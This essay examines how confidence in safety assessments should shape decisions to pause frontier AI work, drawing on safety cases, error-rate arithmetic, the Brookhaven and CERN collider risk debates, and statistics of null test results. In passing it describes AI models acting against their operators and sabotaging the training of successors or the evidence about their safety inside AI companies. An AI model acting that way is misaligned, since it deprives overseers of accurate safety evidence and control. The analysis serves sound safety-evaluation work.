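# How confidence in safety assessments affects whether risky AI research is paused

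## What a safety assessment says and what can be paused

A safety assessment is a judgement, based on tests and argument, of how much harm a system or project could cause. In artificial intelligence, the subject is usually a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Assessors try to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act against the people who run it. The developer then continues or pauses. A pause is a halt to training, internal use, release or a whole line of research, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Biologists and physicists have faced the same choice over risky experiments.

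Assessors are rarely certain, because their tests only approximate the real danger and nobody fully understands the systems being tested. Confidence here means how strongly the evidence and argument support the assessors' conclusion, not how safe they judge the system to be. An assessor might have excellent grounds for putting the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, or little more than a hunch that it is one in a million. The second estimate sounds safer, but a decision-maker who sees only the number cannot tell that it has little support.

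### Who assesses, and who decides

Developers do most of the safety assessment themselves. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in-house specialists draft the assessment. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer then decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead.

Outside evaluators mostly work at the invitation of AI companies. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023) describes an early case in which OpenAI gave the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, access to GPT-4 before its release. Anthropic did the same with two Claude models. The team concluded that the versions it tested lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. According to *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026),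 safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick. That is slightly overstated, since governments also test some models.

Britain set up its AI Security Institute after the first AI safety summit in 2023 to test the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse. The institute's access to new models is not secure. The Trump administration had asked American developers to withhold them from the institute before release, and reportedly dropped the request in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A British minister said the testing would continue (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The institute's American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.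 By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

The United States also has a newer, voluntary arrangement, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order, published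 in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or clearance, so the company still decides whether to release its model.

Many assessments come just before a release, but Anthropic also publishes one every three to six months, whether or not a release is near. When the company determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the public may learn about these risks only after the company has started using the model.

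### The claim and what stands behind it

A safety claim is the concluding sentence of an assessment, such as "the risk is very low". A complete claim would specify the harm, the setting and the period it covers. Many claims omit all three, so readers have to assume them.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another concerns models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or whose research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. A developer can at least design tests for the weapons threshold, but to judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, someone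 has to estimate how fast it would have been without AI's help.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the safety case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. A developer who shows that a model falls below every threshold must also explain why models below those thresholds are safe, because a company can set a threshold in the wrong place.

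A risk report gathers the evidence for and against danger and estimates the overall risk. It does not have to conclude that the system is safe, whereas a safety case is written to defend that conclusion. Anthropic's risk reports cover the company's released models and some internal ones, describe the safeguards in place, and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests another way to offset the one-sidedness of a safety case, which is to have outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and have the evaluator read both before ruling.

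### What can stop

"Pausing AI" can mean at least four different things, and each raises its own question for the assessors.

| What stops | What may continue | What assessors need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Use of existing models | Whether further training will produce dangerous abilities |
| Internal use | Training and isolated testing | What the model could do with access to the company's code and systems |
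| A release | Internal use | What outsiders could do with the model, including by getting round its safeguards |
| A line of research | Unrelated work | What anyone could build from the findings |

An assessment made for one row may be nearly useless for another. A company about to release a model may find that its filters reliably block requests for help with weapons, which is a good reason to think the public product is safe from that misuse. But inside the company, staff may use the model with fewer restrictions, and the model may be writing the code that trains its successor. Tests of the public filters don't measure the risk that the model will sabotage work there. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by a model to lie mostly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of later systems and with the evidence about their safety.

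How far a conclusion carries also depends on the argument behind it. Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four families:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
- control: it could not do so given the restrictions and monitoring around it
- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended
- deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it safe

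An argument that a model is incapable of causing harm should hold for a general release if it holds for a small trial, but an argument that relies on controls fails as soon as someone removes them. Neither argument covers the model that another month of training would produce. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the developer has to write a new safety case once extra training uses more than a tenth of the original run's computing power.

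Whole lines of research are even harder to assess. The method behind a harmless model can still be dangerous if it is published and another group can apply it on a larger scale without safeguards. An assessor who has tested only the model can say little about this risk. Stopping the research also would not withdraw the models already in use.

In their 2023 paper, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme that covers most of the table. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and add precautions, and work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds. The pause would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and delay publication of related research.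 Alaga and Schuett were less sure about stopping the research itself.

They outlined four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. Competition law is one obstacle, since rival companies would be agreeing to hold back products. Another is deciding what counts as failing a test. If the bar for failing is high, few companies pause unnecessarily, but some dangerous models get through. They left open where to set the bar. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is close to a consensus, but only about cases where tests have found something.

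### Safety shown, danger shown, neither shown

A safety assessment can end in one of three ways. Assessors may show safety, meaning their evidence and argument are strong enough to support a claim of acceptably low risk within a stated scope. They may show danger, for instance by getting the model to do the harmful thing or a close substitute for it. Or they may show neither.

A test that looks for danger and does not find it gives a null result, which does not show safety on its own. For an inability argument, Clymer and colleagues would have a team of mock attackers work out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, and design tasks that the model would have to be able to do first. The model must fail those tasks even after being trained to succeed at them. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out the ability if it were there, that the model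 will not gain the ability later, and that real attackers will not think of much better methods than the mock ones did. If any of these is missing, the model's failures on the tasks leave the assessors in the third position, with neither safety nor danger shown. Showing danger is usually easier, because one convincing demonstration can be enough.

Some real assessments fall near the middle of the confidence range. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote in the same notice that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company published a separate report on the risk of sabotage rather than rely on that judgement alone.

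When an assessment shows neither safety nor danger, the burden of proof determines whether the developer may proceed. Under a safety-case regime, the developer may not proceed until it has shown safety, whereas the 2023 pausing scheme lets it continue because no model has failed a test.

### One test, three reports

Suppose evaluators give a model 300 attempts at a planning task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. The model fails every time, and the evaluators consider three ways to report the result.

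"We found no danger" means only that the evaluators looked and found none. The statement would be true even if they had made only three attempts, or had designed the task so badly that no model could pass it. To judge how much it is worth, readers need to know how thoroughly the evaluators looked.

An evaluator who writes "We cannot rule out danger" is describing the limits of their evidence. The statement is almost always true, since no finite test excludes every possibility. It also doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. An evaluator who thinks the chance is one in ten could write it, and so could a careful one who thinks it is one in a billion.

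"We showed that the danger is below 1%" is the only version with a number that someone else can check. If the model succeeded on 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Seeing 300 straight failures is therefore fair evidence that the true rate is lower than 1%. The chance of 100 failures in a row would be 37%, so evaluators who had seen only 100 could not justify the claim.

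Even with 300 failures, the evaluators have shown less than the wording suggests. Their 1% is a rate of success per attempt on a substitute task. Someone who tried 100 times with a model that succeeded 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from that rate, the evaluators would have to argue that the task resembles the real thing and estimate how many people would try. The limits that researchers suggest for catastrophe cover a period of time rather than a single attempt. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the whole period of use as an example, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least a thousand people.

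The same 300 failures raise three separate questions: what the assessment shows, what its readers take it to show, and what the decision-maker should do. The assessment shows a low rate of success on one task under test conditions. A manager who reads "we found no danger" may take it to mean "it is safe", and one who reads "we cannot rule out danger" may be alarmed, although both sentences describe the same record. The decision need not follow the finding, because it depends partly on things no test of the model measures, such as the consequences of a delay and whether competitors would stop too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's risk reports allow the company to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed.

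## How likely it is that the argument for safety is wrong

An assessor who puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion is assuming that the argument behind the figure is sound. It may not be. The assessor could have relied on a mistaken theory, left something important out of the model, or slipped in the arithmetic, and the chance of that is surely larger than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a formula that keeps the two risks apart. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

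P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The overall chance of catastrophe is the sum of two terms. The first is the stated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument holds. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. A flaw means that nobody can rely on the argument any more, but the project may still be safe.

Suppose the stated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in 10,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the harm occurs is then one in ten million, which is a hundred times the stated risk and accounts for almost all of the total. Refining the calculation would be wasted effort, because even if the assessor reworked it and got one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in ten million.

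Ord and colleagues are concerned with stated risks so close to zero that the true risk can hardly be lower, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate. For an ordinary risk, a flaw in the argument could just as easily have made the risk look too high as too low. The correction also matters much less for larger risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001%, but only raises a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

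### How often careful work contains errors

To get a rough idea of P(not A), Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research, mostly for honest mistakes. One statistical model suggests that they would retract between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the times they give a drug. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%.

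None of these is quite the rate an assessor needs. A rounding slip seldom overturns a conclusion, so the 11% is probably too high. Retractions cover only serious flaws that somebody noticed. Ord and colleagues regard one in 1,000 as an optimistic figure for a published argument. That figure is a guess, but it is far more defensible than one in a billion.

They also divide the ways of failing into three, because an assessor can check each separately. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The theory may be right but the model too narrow. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Or the calculation may be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe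 in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The argument is sound only if it survives all three:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Expert review reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how a magnet unit at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, blew up during a test in 2007. The director of the laboratory that built the unit said four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces".

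### Brookhaven, 1999

Ord and colleagues' most detailed case study is the safety of particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical specks of a different form of matter. Under some theories, a strangelet could convert every nucleus it touched into the same matter, and eventually the whole Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press reported the idea. The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, as Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

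The panel's first argument was theoretical. A disaster would require four things, each of which the panel thought unlikely: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small strangelets would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge, so that they attracted nuclei. The second argument was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon's surface for billions of years without destroying the Moon. In the revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues called the disasters "firmly excluded by compelling arguments" and saw no reason to delay the collider.

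Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three theorists at CERN, had found a gap in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at close to the speed of light and probably break up, whereas a collider could make one almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), they looked instead at cosmic rays that meet nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this they calculated that the risk was at most about two in a billion per year of running. They concluded that the collider was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", and that it could run safely for 500 million years.

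Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the annual risk it was meant to establish.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) took the CERN figure at face value and objected to the 
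risk it allowed. Over ten years that risk is two in 100 million, and with six billion people alive, this amounts to an expected 120 deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He also pointed out that the limit permits one expected destruction of the Earth every 500 million years, which is hard to describe as safe. The first version of the Brookhaven report was worse, because it said that a limit of roughly one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

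Kent did not think the collider was dangerous. He stressed that these figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But he objected that the limits could not justify the reassurance people drew from them. The Brookhaven authors accepted this. In the revised version they dropped the reassuring descriptions, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. By Kent's account, though, the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the original.

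Two years later, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out a different problem. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. The collider had been running for five years by then. The flaw was limited, because other planets and very old stars have survived too. It mattered most for a scenario in which a collision triggers a change in empty space that spreads at the speed of light, so that nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to correct the argument, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that their correction contained "a fundamental error".

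### The Large Hadron Collider

Johnson describes how the reasons given for not worrying about black holes at CERN kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group concluded that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned more work.

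The result was a much better argument. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built it in layers, each of which starts by assuming that the one before has failed:

1. Black holes should decay, on very general quantum grounds.
2. If they don't, most of those that cosmic rays make would still carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped them long ago, without visible harm.
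3. If they are somehow both stable and neutral, their growth depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. Below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole would need longer than the Solar System's lifetime to do damage. Above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that ate dense stars which astronomers can see are at least a billion years old.

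The two ranges in the last layer overlap, so every distance falls within at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga still disputed the conclusion, and Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points.

Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group relied on their work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) and wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". A CERN committee then described the group's report as "proof" of safety. The evidence hadn't changed between the first statement and the last. CERN's chief scientist had already said in 2007 that officials had been instructed to call the probability zero rather than very small.

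Work went ahead at both laboratories mostly because the physicists involved believed the theory and regarded the disasters as fantasy. They may well have been right, but nobody required them to estimate the chance that their reasoning was mistaken, and the people judging the risk were close to the project. Four of the five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper on which the group's black-hole argument rested. *The Black Hole Case* adds that particle physicists vividly feared cancellation. Congress had abandoned a larger collider in Texas in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it. John Ellis, a member of the safety group, called the reviews "a foregone conclusion" in 2010 and said they had no scientific motivation.

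Johnson reads the changing arguments as a sign that the conclusion came first. That is plausible, though the later arguments were also stronger, and none of the flaws critics found revealed an actual danger. The history is a better reason to distrust each report's certainty than to think the machines were unsafe. The Earth's survival doesn't show that the certainty was justified either, because a project with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would almost always end without one.

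### Confidence in an AI safety case

The risk limits that researchers have suggested for AI are not as low as the figures for colliders, but the same correction applies. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example. If a developer is 95% confident in the argument for that figure, and the risk is 10% if the argument is wrong, the total risk is about 0.6%, six times the claim. The risk that remains if the argument fails is also harder to dismiss for an AI model, because a model that seemed incapable of something dangerous in tests may still be able to do it, whereas no accepted theory predicts a dangerous strangelet.

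In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate a confidence figure, like the 95% above, for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which has three stages. First, the developer builds a logical argument from evidence up to the main claim. Second, critics look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument, and the developer answers those it can. Third, the developer decides whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. An argument gets a confidence figure only if it passes the first two stages.

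The part they examined was a claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three smaller claims:

- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day
- staff update the safety case within the next five days
- the developer takes the model offline within one day after that

Each of the three steps needs evidence and a supporting assumption, for instance that a drill of the emergency shutdown resembles a real emergency. The argument also assumes that the steps follow one another without delay. The main claim depends on all seven of these parts.

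If the seven parts are independent and each has probability p of holding, the chance that they all hold is p multiplied by itself seven times. For 95% confidence in the whole:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Each part carries a doubt of 1 − p, so the total doubt is at most 7(1 − p), and confidence in the whole is at least 1 − 7(1 − p), or 7p − 6:

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

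Either way, each part needs about 99.3% confidence. If each part had only 95%, the first method would give about 70% for the whole and the second 65%. With the lower figures that Barrett and colleagues made up to illustrate a realistic case, such as 60% for the evidence on monitoring, the two methods gave 20% and zero. This is a small piece of a safety case, and a case with 70 such parts would need about 99.93% in each.

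A low score means that the argument gives little support to the claim, not that the system is dangerous. The score also falls whenever the developer adds a step with any doubt attached, so a thorough safety case can score lower than a careless one that leaves out its assumptions. The designers of Assurance 2.0 say that the absolute numbers mean little and are best used to compare arguments. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 1 of 19 safety practitioners had a good opinion of such calculations, and 13 had a bad one. The arithmetic is still a useful check on claims of high confidence that rest on a long chain of uncertain judgements.

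### A strong claim or a well-supported one

Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies a developer can use when choosing what to claim. The developer can claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all, and accept a relatively weak argument for it. Or it can claim less, for example that the chance of harm above a certain number of deaths or dollars is no more than some percentage, and support that claim better. They write that belief in the system's safety depends on both the claim and the confidence in it, but don't specify how.

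Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, the total risk depends partly on how high the risk is if the safety argument fails. Suppose a developer could claim zero risk with 90% confidence, or a risk of at most 1% with 99% confidence. If the risk when the argument fails is 20%, the total risk is 2% for the first claim and about 1.2% for the second, so the second is the better basis for going ahead. If the risk when the argument fails is only 5%, the totals are 0.5% and about 1%, so the first claim is better despite the lower confidence in it. The totals are equal when the risk after failure is 11%. A decision-maker therefore needs an estimate of that risk, which neither claim provides.

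### When nobody knows the risk of being wrong

The weakest point in the approach is the missing estimate of the risk if the safety argument is wrong. In the example, the argument puts the risk at one in a billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, so the total risk depends almost entirely on what one assumes for that estimate.

| Risk if the argument fails | Total risk | Multiple of the stated risk |
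|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | 2 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody had much idea how likely the Large Hadron Collider was to cause a disaster if the argument for its safety was wrong. They calculated that, even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed and 1,000 expected deaths were tolerable, that risk would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, though many physicists would have found 0.15% absurdly high. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the assumptions that would defeat their evidence from cosmic rays do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. So even if one argument fails, the general reasons for thinking a disaster improbable may remain.

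So the formula can't settle the dispute, but it can show a decision-maker that the stated figure depends on a second judgement that nobody has defended. A pause may be the time to work on that judgement. Kent thought Brookhaven could have reduced its upper limits substantially with more theoretical work, perhaps combined with cautious experiments to test the physics before the full programme.

Some critics say this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Supporters of the CERN collider argued much like these critics when they joked that quantum physics allows a tiny chance of the machine producing dragons. The collider's opponents were asking about black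 holes, which it might make according to published theories. As Johnson notes, they had never relied on the kind of chance in the joke.

The reply works for the pencil example but is less convincing for ordinary research with a remote but describable danger. The method does demand more caution about such research, and delaying it has drawbacks too. Kent concedes that basic science might one day save many lives, and that this could offset a very small risk.

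Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own estimate. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right, the average risk is still about one in ten million.

### Arguments that fail together

A second argument for safety reduces the risk of error, but much less if it shares an assumption with the first. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 2,000, which is about half the chance for a single argument.

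The Brookhaven panel was reassured that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong at once, and that cosmic-ray evidence supported the same conclusion. Kent warned that the theory and the cosmic-ray limits were not independent. The limits rest on assumptions about how strangelets form, move and break up, and those assumptions might also fail if physicists were badly wrong about strangelets. The CERN argument of 2008 is less vulnerable to this problem because its third layer relies on well-tested physics at larger scales and doesn't need black holes to decay. Even so, the same two people wrote all three layers, so a mistaken habit of thought could affect all of them.

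AI developers have the same difficulty. In the cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues point out that the monitoring, the revision of the safety case and the shutdown may all depend on one budget and one team. Shared causes of failure can help in a chain like this, where every part has to hold. If the parts tend to fail together, there are fewer occasions when any of them fails, so multiplying their separate probabilities of holding underestimates the chance that they all hold. Shared causes are harmful when the developer presents several arguments as backups for one another. Ten tests of a model's hacking ability provide little more evidence than one if they all use the same faulty method of eliciting the model's full ability.

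According to Barrett and colleagues, a second piece of evidence for a claim adds most when, given the first piece, it would be surprising if the claim were false. A failed attack by outside experts, using methods the developer hadn't thought of, therefore adds more than another run of a similar test, whose result would rarely be surprising even if the claim were false.

Involving different people helps for the same reason. Ord and colleagues recommend that others repeat the calculations independently, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Barrett and colleagues suggest that critics attack the safety case first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside it. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. One reviewer thought it helped that they had not started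 out expecting the system to be safe.

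## What it shows when tests find no danger

Many assessments of frontier models find no sign of danger. Even when the wider argument for safety has no flaws, the weight of such a null result depends on how likely the assessors were to find the danger if it was there. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence applies to a test that would have missed the danger anyway, but a null result from a test that would probably have caught the danger is evidence that it is absent.

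### How far a pass should lower the estimate

Suppose assessors think, before any testing, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. They run a test that 95% of safe models pass. The test also misses 30% of dangerous models, which pass as well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a model is dangerous once it has passed:

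P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The tests are passed by 30 of the dangerous models and 855 of the safe ones, so 30 of the 885 models that pass, or about 3.4%, are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous by about two-thirds, from 10% to 3.4%.

If the test misses 90% of dangerous models, 90 dangerous models pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the chance of danger after a pass is about 9.5%. The assessors have learned almost nothing from the pass, although their report would be the same in both cases.

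| Dangerous models that the test misses | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row dangerous models pass exactly as often as safe ones, so the result has no bearing on the question.

People who start with different estimates of danger will end with different ones. After a pass on the test that misses 30%, someone who started at 50% should be at 24%, and someone who started at 1% should be at 0.3%. They can still agree on what the test contributed, because it divided the odds of danger by about three for both of them.

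They can only agree on that if they know how often the test misses, and usually nobody does. Assessors who think the rate is equally likely to be 30% or 90% should use the average, 60%, which leaves the chance of danger at 6.6%.

### How many clean trials are enough

The 300 failed attempts at a weapons-planning task, described earlier, are one case of a general rule. If a model does something dangerous with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

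(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%, and a more careful write-up cannot lower it. A single dangerous result among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. A bound of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million requires 3 million.

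Developers can run a model thousands of times fairly cheaply, so they can often run enough trials. Making those trials independent is harder, since 3,000 rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one trial. People who want to misuse a model also search for a prompt that works rather than choosing prompts at random, and they can then share the one they find.

The software that flies aircraft and controls trains has posed the same problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what testing could establish about such software. The requirement most often quoted for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

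Littlewood and Strigini assumed that failures arrive at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no idea what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer who wanted even odds of a billion hours without a failure would first have to watch a billion such hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

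An observer who already has good reason to trust the software can start from a stronger belief. But Littlewood and Strigini worked through an example in which the goal was a million hours and the test lasted 1,000. The observer had to more or less believe in the million hours from the start, so the test hardly affected the conclusion.

They then looked for other grounds for such a belief and found each too weak. If a development method has succeeded in all of its n projects so far, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Separate teams can write backup versions, but these tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all this evidence helps, but not nearly enough. According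 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

The software may still be reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year for a long time. But people learned that by using many copies, and nobody would want to measure the rate of catastrophes that way.

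Two of Littlewood and Strigini's warnings apply to AI almost unchanged. First, a test record predicts failures only in conditions like those of the test. Second, after engineers repair a fault, the earlier hours without failure no longer count for much, since there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system. Likewise, when a developer retrains a model after it fails a safety test, the tests it passed before retraining no longer count for much.

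### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Readers easily take "no significant difference", a common way of reporting a null result, to mean "no difference". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could also use to make a dangerous virus. The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no experience of such work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

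The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Neither group received a protocol or training on the equipment. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything in the range from roughly a three-quarters cut in the success rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase.

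The trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase for people like its participants using the models it tested, but only weak evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a more sensitive trial. They expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but the tasks proved much harder. Using the success rate they saw, they calculated that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and then learned only that the difference was not significant at the 5% level, should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%.

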